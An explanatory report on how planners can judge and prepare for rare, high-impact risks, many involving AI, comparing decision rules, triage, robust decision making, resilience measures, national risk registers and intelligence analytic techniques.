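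The answer changes if the measure is hard to undo. Suppose it is a $20 billion structure that lasts until the end of the ten years. Building it now gains an average of $5.25 billion. Waiting a year for the study, then building only if the chance is 1%, gains an average of $12.5 billion.

Study should come before action when the result could change the decision, the measure is expensive or irreversible, and the threat is unlikely to occur in the meantime. Delay is wrong when the harm could become irreversible before the study is finished, or when the measure costs so little that no plausible result would be a reason not to take it. The economist Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, makes a similar distinction. Waiting to see can work for sulfur dioxide, which leaves the air quickly, but works badly for carbon dioxide, which stays much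 longer. If the carbon dioxide concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 a century later, compared with 280 before industrialization. Releasing an AI model for anyone to download is similarly hard to undo, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Sunstein (2006) notes in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* that officials may also delay precautions without justification when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Calling for another study is an easy way to delay, so every study needs a deadline and a statement of which results would lead to which decision.

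### Fat tails

The calculations so far compare expected values, the average results of each choice. The main objection to this method is that a number nobody can check may determine the answer. If the two estimates for C are equally likely, its expected loss is $5.05 billion a year, and 99% of that comes from the higher estimate.

The problem is worse when a threat can be of any size. Larger losses are usually less likely, so the total expected loss depends on whether probability falls faster than losses grow. Suppose a $10 billion loss has a 1% chance each year, and the chance falls by a factor of 100 each time the loss grows tenfold. The $10 billion loss then adds $100 million a year to the expected loss, the $100 billion loss adds $10 million, and the $1 trillion loss adds $1 million. In this case, the planner can ignore the largest events. If the chance falls only by a factor of five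 each time, the contributions are $100 million, $200 million and $400 million. The largest events then matter most, and the total keeps growing as the planner includes larger ones.

A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme events falls slowly as they get larger, and a thin tail if it falls exponentially or faster. Ordinary data may not show a planner which kind of tail a distribution has. Weitzman compares two curves for the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For warming of at least 10°C, the thin-tailed curve gives 7 chances in 10 million and the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4%, 20,000 times as high.

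Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that under certain assumptions, including no effective limit on losses, society would give up everything it has to avoid a fat-tailed disaster. Weitzman doesn't recommend this, but the theorem implies that any limit an analyst adds to get a finite answer may determine that answer. If two advisers seem equally credible and only one describes a fat tail, Weitzman would lean towards that adviser, for the same reason people insure their houses against fire.

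Another economist, Nordhaus, replies in the discussion draft *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Society would then spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus also examined falls in output in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of more than 50% were not especially rare, but the tail of the distribution was too thin for the theorem to apply unless people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe.

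The asteroid example is a convincing objection to unlimited spending. The historical data are less reassuring about AI outliers, because a country in crisis could usually trade with others or receive aid, which would be much harder if an AI failure struck every country at once. Both economists mention AI in passing. Weitzman lists "runaway rogue computers" among the possible global catastrophes that rival climate change, and Nordhaus includes "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that justify attention to tails.

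Nordhaus suggests a way to test whether a plan depends on the rarest events. Officials deciding how close to a fault line people may build can start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance each year, then repeat the analysis with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the safe distance stays near 100 meters, they can ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 meters, the plan depends on which cutoff they choose. A planner can run the same test on an AI threat by adding larger and less likely versions of it.

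### Regret, ruin and thresholds

Other rules need less information about probabilities. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. In the one-year decision about C, buying the measure has a regret of $1.95 billion if the chance is 0.01%, and not buying it has a regret of $3 billion if the chance is 1%. Buying has the smaller maximum regret, so the planner buys the measure without having to judge which estimate is more likely.

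That is also a weakness, because an absurd estimate counts as much as a well-supported one. The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose a colleague suggests scrapping an existing safeguard, which would gain $2 billion if the chance is 0.01% but lose $10 billion if it is 1%. The rule rejects this option, but including it raises the greatest regret from buying the new measure to $3.95 billion. The greatest regret from doing nothing is still $3 billion, so the rule now favors doing nothing.

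Precaution against ruin focuses on the worst outcome. Planners who follow its strict form, maximin, pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who doesn't know the odds would sensibly take the second. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner defends maximin when people cannot assign probabilities, care little about what they give up and face an alternative they could hardly accept. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic.

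Few AI decisions meet all these conditions, because people often care a great deal about what they would give up. Sunstein objects that avoiding the worst case may be very expensive, create new dangers or sacrifice huge benefits. The law review article *Maximin* calls these possible benefits "miracles" and suggests they may be a mirror image of worst cases. A ban on medical AI would prevent the deaths in the Nigerian scenario, but it could also prevent a cure. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that strong precaution forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk.

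Oddly, a planner who applied maximin strictly would also reject the $2 billion measure against C. The measure only halves the chance of disaster, so the worst outcome would still be a $1 trillion loss, plus the $2 billion spent. A more sensible version of the rule would give extra weight to reducing the chance of ruin, but the planner would then have to decide how much.

Many organizations ignore threats whose probability falls below a threshold. This saves time and stops far-fetched stories from taking over the agenda. But if 100 independent threats each have a 0.9% chance of happening this year, a 1% threshold excludes all of them, even though the chance that at least one will happen is about 60%. Anyone can also get a threat under the threshold by dividing it into narrower ones. It is therefore safer to apply a threshold to the combined probability of a whole group of threats with similar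 effects than to a single scenario.

Sometimes a planner can avoid choosing between rules by calculating the break-even probability, above which a measure is worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

For C, the break-even probability is $2 billion ÷ ($1 trillion × 0.5), or 0.4% a year. That lies between the two estimates, so the planner needs better information or a rule for acting without it. If a $40 million measure had the same effect, the break-even probability would be 0.008%, which is below the lowest estimate, so the measure would be worth buying without further study. Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when uncertainty has limits, but points out that it fails when both costs and benefits could be almost anything.

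### When a vivid story could capture the budget

Suppose someone proposes scenario D, which would cause a loss of $1,000 trillion and has a one-in-a-million chance each year. Its expected loss is $1 billion a year, twice that of B. If a skeptic cuts the probability by a factor of 1,000, the proposer can restore the expected loss by claiming a loss 1,000 times larger. An organization that followed expected value without limits would spend its budget on the scenarios with the most extravagant claimed losses.

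No disaster can destroy more than there is, which limits how much an outlier can add to the expected loss. That limit can still be very high. Weitzman roughly estimates the loss from a 1-in-20 chance of warming that amounts to the death of humanity at about ten years of income per person, based on the payments Americans accept for small risks to their own lives. He says the calculation has serious flaws and offers it to show how hard it is to set a limit.

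A more useful question is what a measure would change. Nordhaus notes that if no policy can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, those impacts make no difference to the choice of policy. Anyone proposing scenario D should have to name an affordable action and show which step in the scenario it would interrupt. This requirement excludes many scenarios, but one with a cheap and plausible remedy deserves consideration.

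Planners considering a measure against an outlier threat should look for an equally plausible scenario in which the measure itself does harm. If it would concentrate control of AI in one agency, for example, someone could write an equally alarming scenario about that agency. When the evidence for both scenarios is equally thin, neither should determine the budget.

None of these defenses is complete, so planners also need a fixed spending limit for outliers. With a separate budget, a new outlier scenario competes for money only with other outliers, not with well-understood threats. Evidence from outside the scenario, such as a successful test of one of its steps, is a good reason to exceed the limit, but a more frightening version of the scenario is not.

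### A triage procedure

Each outlier should get one of four decisions: drop it with reasons, watch it, study it or prepare for it. A planner can reach the decision in five steps:

1. Check the causal chain with a specialist. If it has a fault that its authors cannot repair, drop the outlier.
2. Group the remaining outliers that a single measure would help with.
3. Find the cheapest useful measure and calculate its break-even probability.
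4. Compare that figure with the estimated range. If the whole range is higher, prepare. If the whole range is lower, watch. If the break-even figure falls inside the range, study.
5. Record the decision, the reasons, the person responsible and a review date.

Grouping the outliers before calculating can change the result. If the $2 billion measure halved the risk from ten separate threats like C, it would break even if each had a probability of about 0.04%, instead of the 0.4% needed for C alone. Measures that help in many scenarios are therefore often the best way to deal with outliers that would not justify spending on their own.

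If a study would finish too late to act on, the planner should take whatever part of the measure is cheap or easy to reverse while the study continues. For C, that might mean signing an option to buy equipment without yet paying the full price.

The table applies the four decisions to scenarios from the threatcasting workshops. The circumstances are invented.

| Decision | Example | When to review it |
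|---|---|---|
| Drop, with reasons | A blackmailed programmer crashes the stock market, but a specialist shows that trading limits would stop the sales | When the exchange changes its limits |
| Watch | AI doctors share a hidden flaw, but the country does not yet let AI diagnose patients alone | When the health ministry considers allowing it |
| Study | Thieves alter the AI that controls oil production, and engineers disagree about whether separate meters would reveal it | In three months, when the meter tests end |
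| Prepare | False orders delay parts for a port's radiation detector, and a spare detector is worth its price | After the spare arrives, then once a year |

"Watch" should mean that a named person checks for particular signs. Otherwise, the outlier has in effect been dropped with no record of why.

Triage takes time, and urgent work on likely threats can easily use all the time a team has. A team should therefore reserve a share of its analysts' time for outliers, though no evidence shows what the right share is. Martin and Pindyck offer a way to choose which catastrophes to avert, but it requires the probability of each catastrophe, the damage it would do and the cost of averting it. Planners lack these estimates for outliers.

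Calculating the value of information doesn't settle what share of a team's time should go to outliers, either. Suppose studying one outlier costs $20,000 and a useful result is worth $480 million, as in the example of the 80% reliable study. Studying outliers would then break even if only one in 24,000 studies had such a result. By this reasoning, very high stakes could again justify spending all of the team's time on outliers.

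A team of ten might start by reserving 10% of its time for outliers, equal to one full-time analyst. This figure is only a convention. The team should record how many outliers it reviewed, how many hours each took and which decisions the reviews changed. The share is probably too small if a backlog of unreviewed outliers builds up, and too large if analysts keep returning to the same scenarios without learning anything new. The team should not cut the share just because a year passes without a disaster.

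Every decision needs a review date, including a decision to drop an outlier. Decisions that depend on what AI cannot yet do should be reviewed more often. The record should state the limit precisely, such as "no AI model can take over a hardened company network without human help", so that anyone who reads about a new test result can tell when to reopen the case.

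## Preparations that do not depend on predicting the threat

A hospital manager who reads the story of the failing AI doctors can find out how long the hospital could work without its diagnostic system, even though the manager cannot look up the chance that the system has a hidden flaw. Suppose 180 patients a day need an urgent diagnosis, and the doctors can diagnose only 150 patients a day without AI. On the first day without the system, 30 urgent patients would go undiagnosed, whether the outage was caused by a flaw, a cyberattack or an unpaid bill.

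The manager now asks which losses the hospital could not bear, rather than which event will happen. This approach suits outlier threats because people who cannot estimate how likely a threat is may still know a great deal about their own weak points.

### Taleb's advice and a futurist's reply

Taleb advises limiting exposure to threats instead of trying to predict them. Goodwin and Wright cite an article in which Makridakis and Taleb recommend combining insurance against large losses with small bets that could bring large gains. Taleb also recommends holding idle capital, which he compares to the body's duplicate organs.

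*In a fowl mood* (Millett, 2010) describes the "barbell" that Taleb proposes for investors as a mix of very safe and very speculative investments with nothing in between. Someone with $100 million might keep $90 million in the safest assets and spread $10 million over many long shots. They could lose at most about $10 million, as long as the safe assets really are safe. Someone who puts the whole sum into medium-risk investments has to trust an estimate of how far they could fall. The barbell's drawback is the low return on the safe part.

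Similarly, a hospital could use AI freely for appointment letters, where mistakes are easy to correct, and keep proven methods wherever one hidden error could kill hundreds of people. The comparison is imperfect because holding cash harms nobody, whereas patients may die if a hospital refuses a good diagnostic system.

Goodwin and Wright present two remedies as alternatives, protecting the organization or challenging its thinking, but most organizations can do some of both. Challenging an organization's thinking helps only if it leads someone to imagine the event, whereas protection works even if nobody does.

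Millett, a consulting futurist, has more faith in imagination. He agrees that trends cannot reveal sudden breaks, but thinks Taleb underestimates how long trends last, since they rest on laws, institutions and habits. Taleb counts scenarios among the "suckers' methods". Millett replies that they have proved imaginative "to the point of recognizing potential Black Swans", but gives no example. Bank directors, by contrast, overlooked the subprime crisis. Goodwin and Wright found only one study of whether scenario planning improves company performance. It covered 22 water companies and 25 IT consultancies, which they considered too few to support even tentative conclusions.

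Scenarios can help an organization protect itself even if they are poor predictors of the next disaster. Working through a scenario about refrigerators can reveal that a port has only one source of spare parts, whether or not the scenario ever comes true.

### Listing consequences instead of events

Some specialists in crisis management advise companies to prepare for a varied portfolio of crises, including ones that seem unlikely. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, point out that nobody has shown whether this is worth the cost, and consider it impossible to prepare for every scenario. Planning by consequence makes the task smaller, because many different events cause the same few kinds of loss:

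1. List what each scenario would do to the organization, including the outliers, without asking how likely it is.
2. Group the consequences that recur, such as loss of communications, loss of trusted information and failure of a shared supplier.
3. Find measures that would reduce the harm in each group.
4. Compare the cost of each measure with its benefits in familiar scenarios, and then add the outliers.

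The UK prepares partly for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services, "regardless of their cause" (UK Government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). It does so with national stockpiles and expert response teams.

In this invented example, a port city's emergency office considers two familiar scenarios and two outliers. The failure of a cloud computing supplier would cut communications and stop shared services. Faked orders from officials during a flood would destroy trust in information. The flaw in the AI doctors would also destroy that trust, and it would be a failure of a shared supplier. The false food orders would corrupt the information that freight companies rely on. The table gives each measure's yearly cost and how much it would save in each scenario, in millions of dollars.

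| Measure | Yearly cost | Cloud supplier fails | Faked official orders | AI doctors share a flaw | False food orders delay detector parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup radio network | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirming orders through a second channel | 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Training staff to work without AI | 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Spare radiation detector | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The office thought of the staff training only because of the story about AI doctors. But if the cloud supplier has a 5% chance of failing each year, the training saves an average of $1.5 million a year from supplier failures alone, which is more than it costs. The office can therefore approve the training without estimating the probability of a hidden flaw.

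Comparing a measure's costs and benefits is a better way to judge it than counting the scenarios in which it helps. The radio network helps in both familiar scenarios, but if faked orders have a 2% chance each year, it saves only $0.7 million a year and costs $1 million. The spare detector helps in only one scenario, but it is worth its price if that scenario has more than a 0.04% chance each year.

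Broad groups can also hide important differences. Trained staff can take over when a cloud supplier fails because everyone notices at once, but their training can't protect patients from AI doctors' wrong answers until someone discovers the flaw.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, a method developed by researchers at RAND, helps planners find an option that gives acceptable results across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in the most likely one. The steps are:

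1. State the options and the worst result that would be acceptable.
2. List the uncertain quantities and the range of values each could take.
3. Calculate the result of each option for many combinations of values, usually with a computer model.
4. Find the conditions in which each option fails.
5. Change the options to remove their weaknesses, and calculate again.
6. Judge whether the remaining conditions for failure are likely enough to matter.

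Suppose a health ministry is deciding how to use diagnostic AI. In a year without a serious flaw, AI alone saves 500 more lives than no AI. Requiring a laboratory test before acting on any fatal diagnosis reduces the gain to 400, because some patients start treatment later. A hidden flaw would kill 20 patients a week until someone noticed it. The ministry hopes the tests would prevent 90% of these deaths, but the true figure could be 50%. The table shows the net number of lives saved in a year with a flaw.

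| Option | Noticed at once | After 10 weeks | After 26 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 500 | 300 | −20 | −540 |
| With tests that prevent 90% of deaths | 400 | 380 | 348 | 296 |
| With tests that prevent 50% of deaths | 400 | 300 | 140 | −120 |

Suppose the ministry insists on doing no worse than it would without AI. AI alone fails that standard when a flaw goes unnoticed for more than 25 weeks. The tests fail it only if they prevent few deaths and the flaw goes unnoticed for more than 40 weeks. A real study would vary more quantities, and six quantities with five possible values each have 15,625 combinations, so planners use a computer.

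The tests, which look like the robust choice, result in 100 more deaths than AI alone in every year without a flaw. Even if any flaw would go unnoticed for a whole year and the tests would prevent 90% of the resulting deaths, AI alone saves more lives on average unless the chance of a flaw is above about 11% a year. Planners who use this method still have to judge probabilities, but only after they know which probability matters and roughly how high it would have to be to change their choice.

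The fifth step can make the choice easier by turning up an option that nobody would have found by arguing about whether a flaw was likely. The ministry could test a random tenth of fatal diagnoses, although the delays in treatment would lead to about 10 deaths a year. If the tests revealed any flaw within four weeks, this option would save a net 490 lives in a normal year and about 410 in a year with a flaw.

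The analysis can reveal only failures within the ranges chosen in the second step. Wright and Goodwin suggest widening these ranges by working backwards from an organization's objectives. Participants estimate the worst possible result, then imagine a worse one and ask whether any circumstances could plausibly produce it. They repeat this until they can write down why a result is implausible. In Wright and Goodwin's example, a London taxi firm's business depends partly on the speed of subway trains. A 30-minute train journey is unlikely to fall below 20 minutes without new investment, but it could become much longer if terrorist attacks led to bag searches.

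It also helps to have people imagine that the bad result has already happened and explain why. In an experiment that Wright and Goodwin cite, this produced more causes than asking what might happen, though the right cause may still be missing.

### Assumption-based planning

Unlike robust decision making, which compares options, assumption-based planning is a way to find weaknesses in an existing plan. Researchers at RAND developed it for the US Army. Planners first list the assumptions that would force a major change to the plan if they proved false. They then ask what could make each one false during the life of the plan.

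For each vulnerable assumption, planners look for two kinds of action. A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedging action limits the damage if it fails. Planners also choose warning signs that the assumption is failing. The table applies the method to an invented security plan for a port.

| Assumption | What could break it | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
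| Detector parts arrive within two days | False orders fill the trucks, or drivers strike | Sign a contract that gives safety parts priority | Keep a spare detector |
| Intruders cannot take over the freight network | A developer releases a more capable AI model | Repair known weaknesses faster | Practice running the port with the network disconnected |
| The scanners will not all fail together | A faulty update reaches every scanner | Update one scanner first and wait a week | Buy a portable scanner from another company |

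In this method, an outlier is useful as an example of what could break an assumption. The appliance story matters to this port because the port relies on quick deliveries. It would not disrupt a port with ten spare detectors, even if it were very likely.

Planners tend to leave out the assumptions they take most for granted, so Goodwin and Wright's remedy of challenging an organization's thinking is useful here. In devil's advocacy, one subgroup defends a plan and another attacks it. In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups develop opposing plans and debate the assumptions behind them. Participants in one study rated both methods above ordinary discussion for questioning assumptions and producing good recommendations, but their ratings do not show that the recommendations were better.

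Other research cited by Goodwin and Wright found that genuine dissenters lead a group to search more widely for information than people who only pretend to disagree, although colleagues tend to dislike genuine dissenters. The group that wrote an outlier scenario may be able to supply one, because its members can say which assumption in the plan their scenario contradicts and have less need to pretend.

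### Spare capacity, separation, reversibility and insurance

Most hedging actions use one of four kinds of protection. All of them cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so they are easy to cut from a budget.

Spare capacity keeps a service running when part of it fails. If a detector is out of service 5% of the time, two independent detectors are both out only 0.25% of the time. The port has to buy, maintain and test the second detector, and a busy manager may start using it for everyday work, which leaves no spare. The second detector also gives little protection if both run the same faulty software.

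Using separate systems limits how far one failure can spread. Suppose 100 clinics use a single diagnostic system with a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw each year. If half of them switch to an independent system that is equally reliable, the chance that some clinics have a flaw rises to about 2%, but a single flaw affects 50 clinics instead of 100. The average harm stays the same, but separation is worthwhile if the country could cope with 50 failing clinics and not with 100. It requires two contracts and two kinds of training, and the systems may still share flaws if their developers used similar data.

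Reversibility means being able to undo a decision. A health ministry can introduce AI in one region at a time and keep paying doctors to practice diagnosis without it so that they retain the skill. This delays the benefits and costs more. The scholar David Collingridge argued that reversibility is difficult for new technologies because people cannot foresee a technology's harmful effects while it is still easy to change. By the time they see those effects, the technology is so much a part of society that changing it is expensive.

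Insurance can replace money lost in a disaster, but it can't undo a patient's death. It works best when few customers claim at once. Suppose each of the 100 clinics pays $150,000 a year for $10 million of coverage. The insurer collects $15 million a year and pays out an average of $10 million. But if all the clinics use the same system, one flaw could lead every clinic to claim its full coverage in the same year. The insurer would then owe $1 billion and might be unable to pay.

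Wright and Goodwin turn part of this into a checklist for any major decision. They ask whether the organization can expand or shrink the investment later, whether the investment adds a different technology, production base or group of customers, and whether insurance is available against extreme losses. Their advice to define a business broadly follows from the same idea. An airline that defines its business as face-to-face communication, rather than flights, could move into video conferencing if air travel stopped, although this would be hard for one that owns 200 aircraft.

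Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper on AI safety, that protection should improve with use. A robust system keeps working under known kinds of stress, and a resilient one recovers after a shock. An "antifragile" system, in Taleb's term, becomes stronger because of the shock. They recommend deliberately causing minor, recoverable failures in simulations or at small scale. A hospital might switch off its diagnostic AI for an hour each month and fix whatever goes wrong.

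This is good advice where small failures resemble large ones, but staff who spend an hour without AI learn little about a month without it. Jin and Lee also claim that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems. The theorem they rely on shows only that someone could hold mistaken beliefs that lead to disaster in any setting with at least three states and two steps, not that people will hold those beliefs.

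### Rules and national plans for rare AI risks

The legal scholar Kolt (2024) applies similar ideas to regulation in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. His five principles for "algorithmic preparedness" are that governments should try to anticipate large-scale harm, use a varied portfolio of measures, choose measures that still work as AI spreads, keep testing new ones, and give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits.

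The portfolio principle is the closest to Taleb's advice. Kolt wants measures that would not all fail for the same reason, aimed at chip makers and cloud companies as well as AI developers and users. He also wants more than one regulator, and suggests letting private auditors compete for AI companies' business. Competition might improve audits, but companies may choose the most lenient auditor, so a government would have to check the auditors' work.

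Kolt's proposal for experiments is more concrete. A government could pay people who find weaknesses in high-risk AI systems, randomly assign them different rewards, and compare the results with those of existing reporting schemes. It could then plant weaknesses and see whether anyone finds them. Based on his principle about scale, Kolt doubts rules that require people to oversee AI, because such oversight becomes too expensive when AI is widespread. The same problem affects every plan that relies on people taking over from a failed system, including the port city's staff training.

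In 2024 Kolt observed that the use of AI received far more attention than dangers during its development. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that helps AI companies comply with EU law, covers both. Developers of the most advanced models commit to identifying severe, large-scale risks, analyzing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and reducing those that are not. They repeat this process if necessary and complete it before putting a model on the market.

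As part of the analysis, companies write systemic risk scenarios, which describe how a model could lead to such harm. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has published a template with sample scenarios and descriptions of unacceptable risk. One sample concerns a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The code does not require this wording, so companies can write their own scenarios.

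It is less certain whether they will include outliers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a guide to testing models against "foreseeable harms". The code appeals to the precautionary principle where scientific data are incomplete, but uses it as a reason for companies to extrapolate current trends in research and adoption. Most outliers have no trend to extrapolate. The experts who led the drafting also warned that staff at the EU's AI Office were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was nobody's job to study developments at the frontier of AI, and they asked for a foresight unit to do this.

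UK planners limit their scenarios differently, by assessing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* defines this as the worst plausible form of a hazard "once extreme or implausible variations have been discounted". Officials judge how likely the scenario is within five years and how much harm it would do. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes the same approach for the 2023 National Risk Register, with a government department responsible for assessing each risk.

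A reasonable worst case helps officials decide how many beds or generators to buy, because planning for the worst imaginable case would have no limit. But officials may discard an outlier as an implausible variation before anyone studies it. A risk that belongs to no department may also have nobody to propose it. The flaw in the AI doctors, for example, could be outside the responsibilities of both health officials and technology officials.

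The UK treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, one that develops over years, rather than as a single emergency. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next risk register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that all risks were under review and that the 2025 register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks to the register in July, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats, and linked the changes partly to AI's effect on cyberattacks.

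The distinction between chronic and acute risks makes sense for gradual changes such as job losses. It works less well for a sudden AI failure, because a chronic risk has no single event for which emergency planners can estimate the staff and supplies needed.

### Resilience and its limits

Many of these measures build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of society's defenses against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands.

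Kapoor and Narayanan explain the reasons in more detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Restricting access to AI depends on what they call "a single chokepoint", and one discovery that made models cheaper to train could make the restrictions ineffective. Freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions provide little extra time. Resilience spreads the defenses across hospitals, schools, power companies and laboratories.

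Their main evidence comes from computer security. Software companies responded to early internet worms by improving their products, fixing weaknesses faster and paying people who reported them, and governments did not restrict computers. Free tools have for years been able to find weaknesses far faster than people can, and defenders gained from them because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

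The history is encouraging, but Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Society could tolerate those attacks while it learned from them because the websites came back. Defenders may also have less time now, because AI's hacking ability can improve faster than a small hospital can replace its software.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments neglect resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Restrictions also put the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find fair.

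If resilience is to become central, governments need a way to tell whether they have enough of it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using indicators to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to risks from advanced AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats resilience as the ability to keep repeating a three-step cycle of adaptation, so a country that adapted well to one threat would still have to show it could do so again.

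The main objection to relying on resilience is that some harm is irreversible. Restoring a city's electricity doesn't bring back the dead, and nobody can recover from human extinction. Kolt imagines attackers who exploit AI in aviation systems to cause a disaster on the scale of September 11, followed by a war. No compensation could make up for this, so prevention is the only adequate response.

Prevention usually requires knowing what to prevent. Locked cockpit doors stop hijackers but not viruses. Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposals for biological weapons include screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would work whether or not the attacker used AI, but they exist only because people studied this threat and identified the steps an attacker would need. They are still prevention, applied at a later step in an attack, and much of the case for resilience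 depends on counting them as resilience.

A planner can deal with the objection by separating losses people could recover from and those they could not. General measures may be enough for recoverable losses, and their cause matters less. But someone has to examine the specific threats that could cause irrecoverable losses, even if the estimates are poor. Those outliers should get priority in the time set aside for analysis.

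General preparedness can also become an excuse for ignoring specific warnings. An official who has stockpiles and a response team can say that the country is ready for anything, and only a disaster would prove the claim wrong. Wright and Goodwin discuss "predictable surprises", disasters for which leaders had the necessary information but did not act. Acting had immediate drawbacks and only vague benefits. Leaders in that position have one more reason not to act if they can say they already prepare for all hazards.

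A planner can easily check the claim by asking, for each outlier, which existing measure would help, at which step, and who would start it. In the port city, radios and second channels would not help with the AI doctors, and trained staff would keep using the system because it seemed to work. The city would still need someone to compare the diagnoses with laboratory results and notice that babies were dying.

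## Watching for an outlier and deciding when to act

Someone who compares AI diagnoses with laboratory results has to know which differences matter, how many should cause alarm and what to do about them. These questions are easier to settle before anything goes wrong, so each outlier that triage puts on the watch list needs a set of warning signs, a person who checks them and an agreed response.

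### From a feared outcome to a list of signs

Intelligence agencies have a method for this, called high-impact/low-probability analysis. It is one of the structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures that make analysts set out their reasoning, which agencies teach from manuals such as CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. Analysts accept that an event is unlikely and ask how it could happen anyway:

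1. Define the outcome precisely.
2. Devise plausible paths to it.
3. Choose indicators for each path.
4. Identify what could deflect events from the path.

A health ministry might define the outcome as at least 100 deaths in one country from the same error in a diagnostic AI. The table lists three possible paths to that outcome.

| Path | Indicators | What could deflect it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the AI on data from too few babies | The AI and the laboratory disagree more often about babies than about adults | A laboratory test before doctors act on a fatal diagnosis |
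| An update introduces an error | Diagnoses of one disease jump within days of an update | Updating one region first |
| Someone tampers with the AI | The software in clinics differs from the developer's version | Automatic checks for altered software |

The same disaster can leave different traces depending on the path that led to it. A ministry that looked only for jumps after updates, for example, would miss a flaw that had been there from the start.

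In "What if?" analysis, analysts assume that the event has already happened and work backwards to the steps that must have led to it. Huber, a former FBI analyst, explains in War Room, a US Army War College publication, that this keeps attention on the run-up to an event instead of its consequences. Huber combines two variables, the attackers' level of organization and their technical skill, to get four versions of the same event. Some indicators fit several versions, and a skilled person working alone may produce almost no indicators.

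A gang that tampers with medical AI has to recruit people and buy access, which others may notice. But an employee with a password may leave no sign until patients die. The ministry can't rely on a warning in that case, so it should spend its money on protection.

The two techniques overlap in practice. Planners can use "what if?" analysis to find paths to an event, then add indicators and deflecting factors. Neither technique produces a probability. According to a CIA (2022) article, "what if?" analysis helps analysts consider more of what might happen, but they sometimes have to forecast how likely an event is.

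The exercise can also distort such a forecast, because a detailed story makes an event seem more probable. CIA analysts have experienced this when using techniques designed for unlikely events, according to *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*. Planners can guard against it by writing down their estimate before they start. If the estimate has risen by the end without new evidence, the exercise is probably the reason.

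### Little evidence that the techniques work

The RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) found that US agencies had greatly increased their use of these techniques but had made little effort to test whether they improve analysis.

The few experiments that Artner and colleagues found had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in two experiments that developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Supporters of scenarios reply that agencies use them to describe possible futures, not to predict.

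Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of intelligence reports and found that the minority using structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes. That is encouraging for anyone worried about outliers, but the techniques weren't assigned at random, so more imaginative analysts may have been more likely to use them. A report that covers more outcomes also doesn't necessarily give better warning.

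Later evidence is less favorable. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) describe a randomized trial of analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts enter hypotheses and evidence in a table and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Half of the 50 analysts learned the technique and used it. Their judgements were no more accurate than the other half's, and less consistent.

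In a new experiment with 161 university students and staff, Dhami and colleagues tested whether the technique's table reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to rely on evidence that supports a favored idea. The standard table, which lists hypotheses in columns, did not reduce it, but a table that listed them in rows did. The technique's designers had not tested whether this choice of layout mattered.

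None of these experiments tested high-impact/low-probability analysis or "what if?" analysis, so the value of these two techniques for warning is still unknown. Gustafson's *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025) adds that countries teach structured analytic techniques differently and that researchers often overlook this, so a result from one country may not apply in another.

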